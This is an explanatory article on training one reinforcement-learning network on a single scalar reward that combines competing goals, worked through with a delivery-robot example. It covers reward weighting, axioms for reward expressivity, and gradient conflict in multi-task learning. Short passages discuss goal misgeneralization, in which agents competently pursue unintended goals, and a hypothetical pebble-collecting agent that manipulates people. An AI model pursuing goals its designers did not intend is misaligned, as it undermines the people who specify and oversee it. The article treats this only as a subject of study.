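# Training one network on one reward for several competing goals: how reward sizes set priorities

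## What does it mean to train one network on one reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results. The program, called the agent, starts in a situation, called the state, and picks an action. The world around it, called the environment, then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward might be points in a video game or the score a grading program gives a chatbot's finished answer. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward, without showing it labelled examples of correct actions.

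In most current systems the agent is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network computes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a delivery robot, the state might be a camera image and a position on a map, and the actions might be to roll forward, turn or stop. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is typically one score for the whole answer.

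The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink the rewards that come later:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting already favours speed slightly. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. For tasks that are sure to end, designers can set γ = 1 and add up the rewards without discounting. Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can yield different returns in different episodes, and training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

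### How rewards change the network

In the standard set-up, the reward goes to the training algorithm, not to the network as an input. The algorithm uses the reward to change the network's parameters. There are two main ways to do this.

A value-based method trains the network to predict. For a state s and an action a, the network outputs Q(s,a), an estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes that action and chooses the best actions afterwards. The policy comes for free: take the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random tries to gather experience. After each step the algorithm compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, made of the reward that has just arrived and the best estimate available in the next state s′:

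Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here η is the step size. Suppose the robot's network predicts 3 for rolling down a corridor, the reward for the step is −1, and the best estimate at the far end is 6. With γ = 1, the target is −1 + 6 = 5, which is 2 more than the prediction, so a step size of 0.1 raises the prediction to 3.2. In a small problem, the algorithm can keep these values in a table and enter the new number directly. With a network, it adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Over many steps, the estimates for the choices that lead to the end of the corridor come to reflect the value of a delivery there.

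A policy-gradient method skips the prediction and has the network output the action probabilities themselves. The agent runs an episode, the algorithm adds up the return R, and the parameters move along

R · Σ ∇ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the probability of the chosen action rises fastest. A large return therefore pushes the network hard towards repeating what it did, and a negative return pushes it away. Shen and colleagues derive this rule from the expected return. The average of the expression over many episodes equals the gradient of the expected return, and the terms that describe the environment drop out because they do not depend on the parameters. The algorithm needs sampled episodes and a score for each, and no model of how the world works.

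In this crude form the rule is very noisy. If all returns are positive, every action the agent takes is pushed to become more probable. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, usually the average return from that state, and use the difference, called the advantage. A trip that returns 4 where the policy averages 6 has an advantage of −2, so its actions become less probable even though its return was positive. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the result, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, and the baseline's effects therefore cancel when averaged over the policy's own choices.

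Many methods learn the baseline with a second network, the critic, which makes predictions much like a value-based method does. So "one network" means that one set of policy parameters must serve every goal, with or without a critic.

### Several goals in one number

Both update rules have room for a single r. A designer with several goals has to combine them first, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

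r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each rᵢ is the reward component for one goal, and each wᵢ is its weight. Lunar Lander, a common test task in which an agent lands a spacecraft, has a reward of this kind. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list its components: a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for firing the engines, and terms for staying upright, nearing the pad, moving slowly and touching down on both legs. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a standard approach for language models with several rewards.

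*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a Chinese reasoning model of that name, describes training a smaller model with and without an added reward for keeping to one language. The answers mixed languages more and more as training went on without this reward. Adding it kept the language consistent without lowering mathematics scores, but coding scores fell slightly. The developers accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output easier to read.

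The total reward is a weighted sum of the components, but each component can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the situation. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a policy's overall expected return is w₁·J₁ + … + wₙ·Jₙ, where Jᵢ is its expected return on component i alone. Any set of non-negative weights therefore gives an ordinary single-reward problem, which has an optimal policy and to which standard algorithms can be applied, as *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

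Changing a reward's weight has the same effect as changing its size. A weight of 2 on a 5-point reward is equivalent to a weight of 1 on a 10-point reward, so *CorrGRPO* (2026) includes fixed weights in the reward components and writes the total as a plain sum.

The delivery robot earns 10 per delivery, loses 1 per step and loses P per broken vase, where P is a positive number the designer has yet to choose. In each episode it has one parcel and three options, and γ = 1.

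| Option | Steps | Chance of breaking a vase | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 0.1 | 10 − 4 − 0.1P = 6 − 0.1P |
| Long route | 8 | 0.01 | 10 − 8 − 0.01P = 2 − 0.01P |
| Stay docked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the components discards the information about how much each goal contributed. If P = 4, a trip by the short route that breaks a vase returns 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, and a trip by the long route that breaks nothing returns 10 − 8 = 2. An algorithm that scores whole trips cannot distinguish them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, treats any two sets of component scores with the same weighted sum as interchangeable. Rewards that arrive step by step carry more information, since the −4 comes at the moment of the crash and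 the network can learn which situations precede it, but no label marks that −4 as damage rather than four steps' worth of delay.

The loss also affects people who inspect the agent afterwards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that ran into a vase when it could have swerved. A single value estimate would show only that swerving scored 3.451 lower. Separate estimates might show that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the estimates separately from the priority given to avoiding the dog.

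MacGlashan and colleagues recover some of this by giving the value network one output per component. But their method improves the policy using the weighted sum of these outputs, so the total still determines what the agent does.

### Why only ratios matter

If we multiply every reward in the robot example by 10, a delivery earns 100, and the penalties become 10 for a step and 10P for a vase. The three expected returns become 60 − P, 20 − 0.1P and 0, each ten times what it was, so the best option is still the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the general rule that scaling a reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, however the environment behaves. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the same result, treated more formally.

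The effect of a vase penalty of 50 therefore depends on how much a delivery and a step are worth. The penalty is severe if a delivery is worth 10 and minor if it is worth 1,000. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the best policy, but adding the same constant to every reward can change it when episodes differ in length.

That claim is also only about the best policy, and the size of the rewards can still affect how training gets there. In the plain policy-gradient rule, the update is multiplied by the return, so rewards ten times as large move the parameters ten times as far per episode unless the designer shrinks the step size to match.

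The invariance also fails when the objective contains a term that the designer forgot to scale. Some methods give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps it exploring. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that with this bonus, the optimal policy becomes less random as rewards grow. Similarly, language-model training commonly subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, weighted by a coefficient β. Multiplying only the answer's score by ten has the same effect on the best policy as cutting β to a tenth. These terms are best treated as further components of the reward, because then only the ratios between components matter here as well.

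### Reward, training and later behaviour

Suppose the robot breaks more vases than its owner will tolerate. Three quite different things could have gone wrong, though P is the obvious place to look first. Discussions of reward design often fail to distinguish the three.

If the reward sets the wrong trade-off, even a perfect learner will break too many vases, because doing so earns the most reward. This is usually called goal misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines as a training objective that does not accurately capture our intentions or values. This mistake is easy to make. In the normal workflow, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, designers assign numbers to events, train the agent, watch what it does and revise the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process", partly because outcomes need not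 change in proportion to the weights. Doubling the reward for a power plant's output, for example, need not double the output.

Even when the reward is right, training may never find the policy that maximises it. The robot may have found the short route early and tried the long one too rarely to learn how much reward it brings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the belief that a trained model optimises its stated objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and splits the shortfall into three errors. Approximation error arises because the network may be unable to represent the best policy, estimation error because the training situations are only a sample of the real ones, and optimisation error because the search for good parameters stops short of the best ones. None of these errors can be negative and in practice none is zero, so the paper concludes that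 the assumption almost surely fails. That is true, but even a robot that misses the maximum by a thousandth of a point fails it. The size of the total error also doesn't show whether the shortfall affects the vases or the deliveries, which matters for a question about priorities.

The last possibility is that the policy does well on the reward in the building where it trained but follows other priorities in the next one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes learned programs that competently pursue an undesired goal in new situations even though the specification was correct. In a well-known case, designers rewarded a game-playing agent only for collecting a coin, but in training the route to the coin also led to the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this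 failure from incompetence. A robot that gets stuck in an unfamiliar doorway has lost some of its ability to navigate. If it instead gets through the new building on schedule but breaks vases on the way, it can still navigate but no longer gives priority to avoiding them.

Experiments by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that the reward may have little to do with such priorities. They trained agents in small toy mazes with +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step, then placed them in mazes with two objects whose relative value the training reward had never set. The agents' preferences were still orderly enough that one score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

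There is no sharp line between a failure of training and a failure in new situations. Maier and colleagues trace misgeneralisation to estimation error, arguing that a model trained on every real situation would never meet a new one. For the robot, though, counting how often it breaks vases back in the training building separates the cases fairly well. If it breaks them about as often as the best policy for the stated reward would, the reward is at fault and the designer should change P. If it breaks more than that, training fell short. If the trouble appears only in the new building, the priorities did not carry over. The same robot can have more than one of these problems.

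## Can one reward number express several goals at once?

The delivery robot's reward fixes an exchange rate between parcels, steps and vases before training begins. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2023). In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward is sufficient to account for intelligence in both animals and machines. They wrote that "a scalar reward signal", meaning a single number, "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences.

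One reward number can express a weighted combination of goals, since a weighted sum is a single number. The dispute is about whether it can also express priorities that do not look like fixed weights.

### Objections to a single number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, one for each goal. They gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

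Combining goals with fixed weights cannot reach every good compromise. Some policies on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one goal without losing on another, are not optimal under any choice of weights. A single number also cannot represent every lexicographic ordering, in which a lower goal counts only between options that tie on all higher ones. However, weighting a given list of components is only one way to build a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some single reward. One such reward gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for all others. But a designer who can write that reward already knows the policy, so there is little need to train the network.

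Silver and colleagues treat the scalar as the general case and multi-objective methods as special ones. Vamplew and colleagues argue the opposite, because a scalar is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, but a method for scalars does not handle vectors. They are right about the algorithms. Still, an agent with a vector must choose between the short and the long route, and Vamplew and colleagues have it maximise a "utility" computed from the vector. That utility could itself be the reward if the designer computes it trip by trip. This can fail if the utility depends on averages over many trips, and several of the impossibility results rely on this difference.

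Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology that animals pursue food, water, safety and company with no master objective. A region at the front of the brain may value all of these on a common scale, but the values shift, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. A scalar reward can capture this shift, because hunger is part of the animal's state and a reward can depend on the state in any way. The robot's reward could likewise penalize delay more when the parcel contains medicine. They also point out that the harm from a mistaken perception need not trade off linearly against the drawbacks of looking longer, and a scalar reward can represent that too. Their remark about timescales is harder to answer. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that no single signal could combine the two.

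They also argue that an agent that sees every component can learn about all its goals at once and adapt quickly when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only totals lacks the information to do so. This is a good reason to record the components, as MacGlashan and colleagues do, but it doesn't affect whether one number can express current priorities.

The last argument is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble and might learn to use tools, persuade people and found a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues say this resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips consumes everything in reach. But the danger comes from leaving people's welfare out of the reward, and a designer can do that with a vector too. A vector with one entry for pebbles and another for speed would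 be no safer. Separate entries do make an agent's trade-offs easier to inspect, as with the vase and the dog.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single scalar reward could in theory produce an agent with many internal goals, since evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals that feel hunger and thirst. They think designing the goals directly is more practical.

### Five conditions on preferences

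Bowling and colleagues asked which preferences make the reward hypothesis true, rather than whether it is true. In their set-up, a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything that happens on one trip. A goal is a ranking of lotteries (probability distributions) over histories, because whether a vase breaks on a given trip depends on chance. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the available lotteries.

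They look for a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, and they let the discount factor vary from step to step. They prove that such a reward and discount reproduce a ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the owner can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
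- Transitivity: an owner who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: an owner who prefers A to B still does so after mixing the same chance of C into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

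A ranking contains no strengths as such, but lotteries reveal them. The owner prefers A to B as strongly as C to D if a coin toss between A and D is as good as a coin toss between B and C. When all five axioms hold, the value u of a history h with a step t in front of it is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

which is the discounted return in another notation. The reward r is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so here too only ratios matter.

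Independence is the axiom that a reasonable owner is most likely to violate. Suppose the owner wants quick deliveries but sets a limit of 0.05 broken vases per episode on average. Without the vase penalty, the short route is worth 6 and breaks 0.1 vases, and the long route is worth 2 and breaks 0.01. The owner prefers the long route because the short one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot goes out or stays docked, which halves the averages for both routes. The short route is then worth 3 and breaks 0.05 vases, which is just within the limit, while the long route is worth 1. The owner now prefers the short route, although the coin flip added the same chance of staying docked to both options. No vase penalty P can reproduce this reversal, because the coin flip halves the difference between the two expected returns without changing its sign.

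An owner who puts vases strictly first, and counts deliveries only when choosing between plans with equal breakage, violates continuity. This owner prefers a clean delivery to staying docked, and staying docked to a delivery that breaks a vase. Continuity requires some chance of breakage at which going out is exactly as good as staying docked. No such chance exists for this owner, because going out is better when the chance is zero and worse when it is any higher. A finite penalty P for breaking a vase always implies a break-even chance. A short trip is worth 6 before any penalty, so its break-even chance is 6/P, which is 10% if P = 60 and 1% if P = 600.

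Both of the robot's routes carry some risk, so the strict owner's robot never leaves its dock, which is probably not what people mean when they say that vases come first.

### Averages, limits and strict priorities

Bowling and colleagues use these axioms to answer the usual challenges to the reward hypothesis. Their example of multiple objectives is a taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that vector rewards can express goals that scalar rewards can't, but reply that every such goal breaks at least one axiom. The disagreement is then about whether the axioms should hold, and it remains open because a designer may care more about a goal than about the axiom it breaks. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention that many people once found the independence axiom implausible.

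They are more critical of constrained decision processes, in which the agent maximises one reward subject to limits on the expected totals of others, as with the 0.05 vases. They show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. They also object that these goals make the right action depend on things that did not happen. Once the coin flip has sent the robot out, the owner wants it to take the short route only because the flip could have kept it at home. If the robot had been certain to go out, it should take the long route, even though the corridor and vases are the same.

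This is odd for one robot on one morning, but less so if an insurer sets the limit for a thousand robots, half of which stay docked on any given day. The coin then represents the rest of the fleet, and it is reasonable for the number of vases one robot may risk to depend on what the others are doing.

Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several components. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of those components can too. This rules out strict priority, a limit on one component, a count of the targets met, and ranking policies by their worst component, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy satisfies. Suppose the robot can bring four parcels a day to Anna or four to Ben, or toss a coin each morning and average two for each. An owner who judges by the worse-served neighbour prefers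 the coin toss. Under any single reward, the coin-toss policy's expected return is halfway between those of the other two policies, so it cannot beat both.

The theorem applies to a reward that must put every pair of policies in the right order, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate defend this requirement by arguing that training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank whatever training does find. This is a fair reason, but a reward that misorders two very bad policies may do no harm. The theorem is much less discouraging for a designer who only needs one good policy to rank first.

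### Rewards that need a memory

When γ-indifference is the only axiom to fail, a single number still exists. The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every whole history, and Bowling and colleagues turn it into a reward by paying, at each step, the amount by which the step changed the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the size of each reward depends on everything that came before it, so computing it may require a complete record.

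*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be adapted to the robot. To spare the carpets, the owner wants the robot to use one corridor in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so left-right and right-left are acceptable, and left-left and right-right are not. The two acceptable plans together use each of the four possible trips once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Whatever rewards the trips are given, both pairs have the same total return, so the acceptable plans cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. The preference between the afternoon corridors depends on the morning's choice, which violates γ-indifference. If the state includes the morning's corridor, the designer can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 for using the other corridor in the afternoon.

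A less strict preference may not require memory. If the owner objects only to right-right, a small penalty for each trip through the right corridor ranks that plan below the other three, but it cannot make those three equally good.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares mean little, because random sets are a poor guide to what designers want. The checking method is more useful. When the designer fully knows a small environment, the method either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, and its running time grows manageably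 with the size of the problem.

A reward vector can replace memory in the corridor example. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses two components and sets a minimum for each. Each trip through the right corridor adds 1 to one component and subtracts 1 from the other. The minimums are 1 and −1, so the robot must make at least one such trip and at most one. Miura proves that two or more components with minimums can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no acceptable policy visits every situation exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. However, a random policy can meet the minimums without being acceptable. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip averages one trip through the right corridor, which meets both minimums, but half the time it uses the same corridor twice.

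Memory also resolves most of the difficulty about pain and hunger. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always working has a total value of 3.00, and always playing has a total value of 1.00. The best plan is to play today and work every day after that, which is worth 3.20. But the agent makes the same calculation every day, so it keeps putting off work and ends up with the plan worth 1.00.

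Pitis proves that no Markov reward can consistently combine goals with different discount factors, if plans that are equally good on every goal must be equally good overall. The fix is to add each goal's current weight to the state and multiply it each day by that goal's discount factor. After the first day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, against 2.68 for playing another day first, so the agent starts work. Vamplew and colleagues were therefore right that different timescales cause trouble, but a single reward can still combine the goals if the state includes the weights. When the discount factors are equal, Pitis's conditions imply an ordinary weighted sum, by a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved about combining people's preferences.

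Risk aversion is partly the same kind of problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the random result, so that the total is always 1. This requires memory, so Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to γ-indifference and suggest adding the earlier result to the state. That fixes the example, but a variance penalty can also violate independence. If the designer scores each lottery by its mean minus twice its variance, a sure 2 beats a sure 0, but an even chance of 2 or 0 scores 1 − 2 = −1 and loses to the sure 0. No reward can reproduce that reversal, even with memory. Skalse and Abate prove a related limit: when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce returns that are a curved function of another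 Markov reward's returns across all possible histories.

They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state records the whole history. They give it little weight because a designer would need to know the environment in detail. A language model writing a single answer is always in such an environment, because its state is the prompt plus the text so far. A grader can score the finished answer by any rule, so objections about memory are weak in this case. A fixed reward still cannot express limits on averages over many answers or strict priorities between risks. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes objectives that cannot be expressed even when every complete trajectory receives its own number.

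### When people decline to compare

Completeness is the axiom that matters most when designers learn a reward from people's judgements. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward that makes those choices likely. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between two utilities, each a single number. People who cannot decide between a fast trip and a careful one have no way to say so, and designers often discard those cases.

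*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows four answers when two trips are compared. The first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The method then fits a utility with several dimensions, in which "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between the trips diverge across goals. If one trip were much faster but much less careful than the other, the pair would be labelled incomparable. Two trips with similar speed and care would be labelled equally good. Other recent methods ask about each goal separately, or assume that people already weigh the goals in their heads.

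The fourth answer makes training harder. With one dimension, standard models have a convex training loss, so any low point the algorithm finds is the lowest. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss for all four answers. Training can therefore stop at a poor solution, and their bound on the learning error includes a term that more data does not remove. The designer must also specify the number of goals in advance. The method produces a set of undominated policies, and someone still has to pick one for the robot to run.

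### What this settles for a designer

A designer can learn more by asking the owner what risk of a broken vase is acceptable than by asking how important vases are. Suppose the owner accepts a risk of up to 2% on a short trip. Then 6/P = 0.02, so P = 300. If the answer stays the same regardless of what broke last week and how often the robot stays docked, fixed weights are enough. If it depends on last week's breakages, the state needs to include a count of them. If the owner insists on a limit that holds on average or refuses any risk, no fixed reward will reproduce the owner's full ranking of policies, and a constrained or lexicographic method fits better.

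Such a method can still train one network. Skalse and Abate point out that if the owner's objective is a smooth function U of the expected returns J₁ to Jₙ, a policy-gradient algorithm can follow it directly. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇U = (∂U/∂J₁)·∇J₁ + … + (∂U/∂Jₙ)·∇Jₙ

At each moment this is the update for a weighted sum, but the weights change as performance on each goal changes, whereas a fixed reward keeps them constant. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose by using fixed weights when the true objective has another form.

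Even a reward that works in one building may fail in another. The instruction "always be able to get back to the dock" is about what the robot could do, whether or not it ever goes back. In a known building, the designer can penalise the robot for entering any spot with no way back. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses this kind of instruction in all environments. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

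## Can one network learn skills that pull against each other?

Even when the reward sets the right trade-off, the network may fail to learn the skills it needs. Suppose the delivery robot must turn left outside the mail room and right outside the kitchen. The two turns belong to different states, so one policy can contain both. A table with a row for each state could store them without interference. But the robot chooses between the short and long routes in the same state, at the same door with the same parcel. It can't take both routes at once, however large its network, so the exchange rate in the reward has to determine which one it takes.

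Even the two turns can conflict in a network, because it has no separate row for each state. The same parameters help compute the action at both the mail room and the kitchen, so a change that improves one turn may make the other worse. The turns also compete for training time. A larger network, more practice or a better algorithm may remove these conflicts, but the choice between routes would remain.

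### When gradients conflict

Suppose a network has only two parameters, and deliveries rise fastest along the gradient g₁ = (4, 0) while vase protection improves fastest along g₂ = (−1, 1). The dot product of these gradients is 4·(−1) + 0·1 = −4. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative.

With equal weights, training follows the sum of the two gradients, (3, 1). For a small step, the change in each goal's performance is proportional to the dot product of its gradient with the direction taken. That product is 4·3 = 12 for deliveries and −3 + 1 = −2 for avoiding vases, so the robot gets better at deliveries but, for the moment, worse at avoiding vases.

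This is correct, because the designer asked for the highest total and the total gain is 10. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict alone does no harm. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high, meaning the gradients change quickly as the parameters move. A full-sized step then improves the dominant goal less, and damages the other goal more, than the gradients indicate.

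Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. It subtracts (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²)·g₂ from g₁, and treats g₂ in the same way:

g₁ becomes (4, 0) + 2·(−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g₂ becomes (−1, 1) + ¼·(4, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (2, 3). Deliveries now gain 8 and vases gain 1, so both goals improve, although the total gain falls from 10 to 9. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

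The direction (2, 3) is also 1.25·g₁ + 3·g₂, so for this one step PCGrad has replaced the designer's equal weights with 1.25 and 3. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove the general result that PCGrad rescales each task's gradient by a factor that changes from step to step, partly at random when there are more than two tasks. That may be harmless if the designer's weights were arbitrary, but it is more of a problem if the designer chose the vase penalty carefully.

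The problem is worst when the gradients are exactly opposed, as (4, 0) and (−1, 0) are. Training on the plain sum, (3, 0), continues to favour deliveries, while PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero and stops. For two goals with convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that their method reaches either the best total or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because training estimates gradients from noisy samples. However, no small change improves both goals on the Pareto front, so two non-zero gradients must point in opposite directions there. PCGrad could therefore in principle stop anywhere on the front, whatever the weights.

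*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) raises the related objection that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. With several tasks, PCGrad works well only if it makes its corrections in random order, which suggests that the "conflicting" part of a gradient is not always the part to remove.

### Fifty tasks for one robot arm

Most of the evidence on shared networks comes from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. Yu and colleagues trained one network on 10 of the tasks and another on all 50. With PCGrad, the first network solved all 10 tasks and the second solved about 70% of the 50. Without it, a single network learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separate networks eventually matched PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15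 million more for the 50.

Much of the gap in these results, which made gradient conflict look like the main obstacle, evidently came from a weak baseline. Kurin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-tuned baseline, normalising the rewards, storing more past experience for training, and adding a standard penalty on large parameters. Simply adding the tasks' losses then did as well as PCGrad on 10 tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, compared with more than a week for PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues searched a limited range of training settings, and they do not rule out situations in which the plain sum does worse.

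Network size explains some of the other gains credited to special designs. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) compared a simple network with several designs that split the work between modules or mix shared parts differently for each task. When they widened the simple network to about as many parameters as each rival, it matched or beat them on both sets of tasks. Widening it further helped, with diminishing returns.

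Most of the benefit came from the critic. McLean and colleagues cut the width of the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 400 and then 200, and performance barely changed as long as the critic kept its full width. Shrinking the critic instead made performance much worse. This may be because the critic has to estimate returns for every task and every action, whereas the policy only has to choose an action. They also found that large networks trained on few tasks showed signs of losing their ability to keep learning, while networks of similar size trained on more tasks did not.

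Modules may still help when the tasks look very different. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict what happens next in 26 Atari video games. It performed competitively using 12 expert modules, fewer than one per game, and did better with more modules. But each module adds parameters, so the improvement may come partly or entirely from the larger size.

In Meta-World, the network receives a label that identifies the current task, so it never has to choose between "close the door" and "press the button" in the same state. In McLean and colleagues' experiments, every task also supplied an equal share of the training samples. The results are encouraging for the robot's two turns, but they aren't evidence about its choice of route.

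### The skill learned first decides what comes next

An agent's actions determine its training data, and this can slow learning even when the skills are compatible. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses the smallest case, which fits the robot's two turns. It has two situations and two actions, and a different action earns a reward of 1 in each situation. The network has a separate parameter for each situation and a shared parameter that favours one action in both, like a general habit of turning left.

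Let J₁ be the probability of the correct turn at the mail room and J₂ the probability of the correct turn at the kitchen. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −½ at every stage of training, so each skill always interferes with the other. If a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂), the skills change at these rates:

J₁ changes at 2a² − ab

J₂ changes at 2b² − ab

Suppose the robot turns correctly half the time at the mail room and 10% of the time at the kitchen. Then a = 0.25 and b = 0.09, so the first skill improves at a rate of 0.1025 while the second gets worse at a rate of 0.0063. Once the first skill is nearly perfect, a is close to zero and the interference stops. By then the second may have fallen to 1%, where it improves at a rate of only 0.0002 because the robot almost never receives the reward for a correct turn at the kitchen. This phase appears as a long plateau on a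 graph of total reward.

Both ingredients contribute to very flat plateaus. These plateaus became much less likely when Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own parameters. They disappeared when the researchers kept the parameters shared but trained the network on the correct answers, because it then learned about the kitchen even if it would rarely have turned right. With both ingredients, 20% of the runs that started with low performance passed through a very flat plateau. With eight situations and eight actions, most runs learned the last skills one at a time, and the time needed to escape each successive plateau grew exponentially.

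An easy partial remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time. If 10% of the robot's turns are random, it still finds the kitchen reward occasionally and keeps learning. Designers can also train on experience from other agents or rebalance the stored data. Sampling tasks by recent progress makes the problem worse because it gives more practice to whichever skill is already improving.

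The analysis is exact for the toy problem and much more speculative elsewhere. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that plateaus in the video game Ms. Pac-Man come from interference between eating pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts. They also point out that many large reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus.

### One network against one module per need

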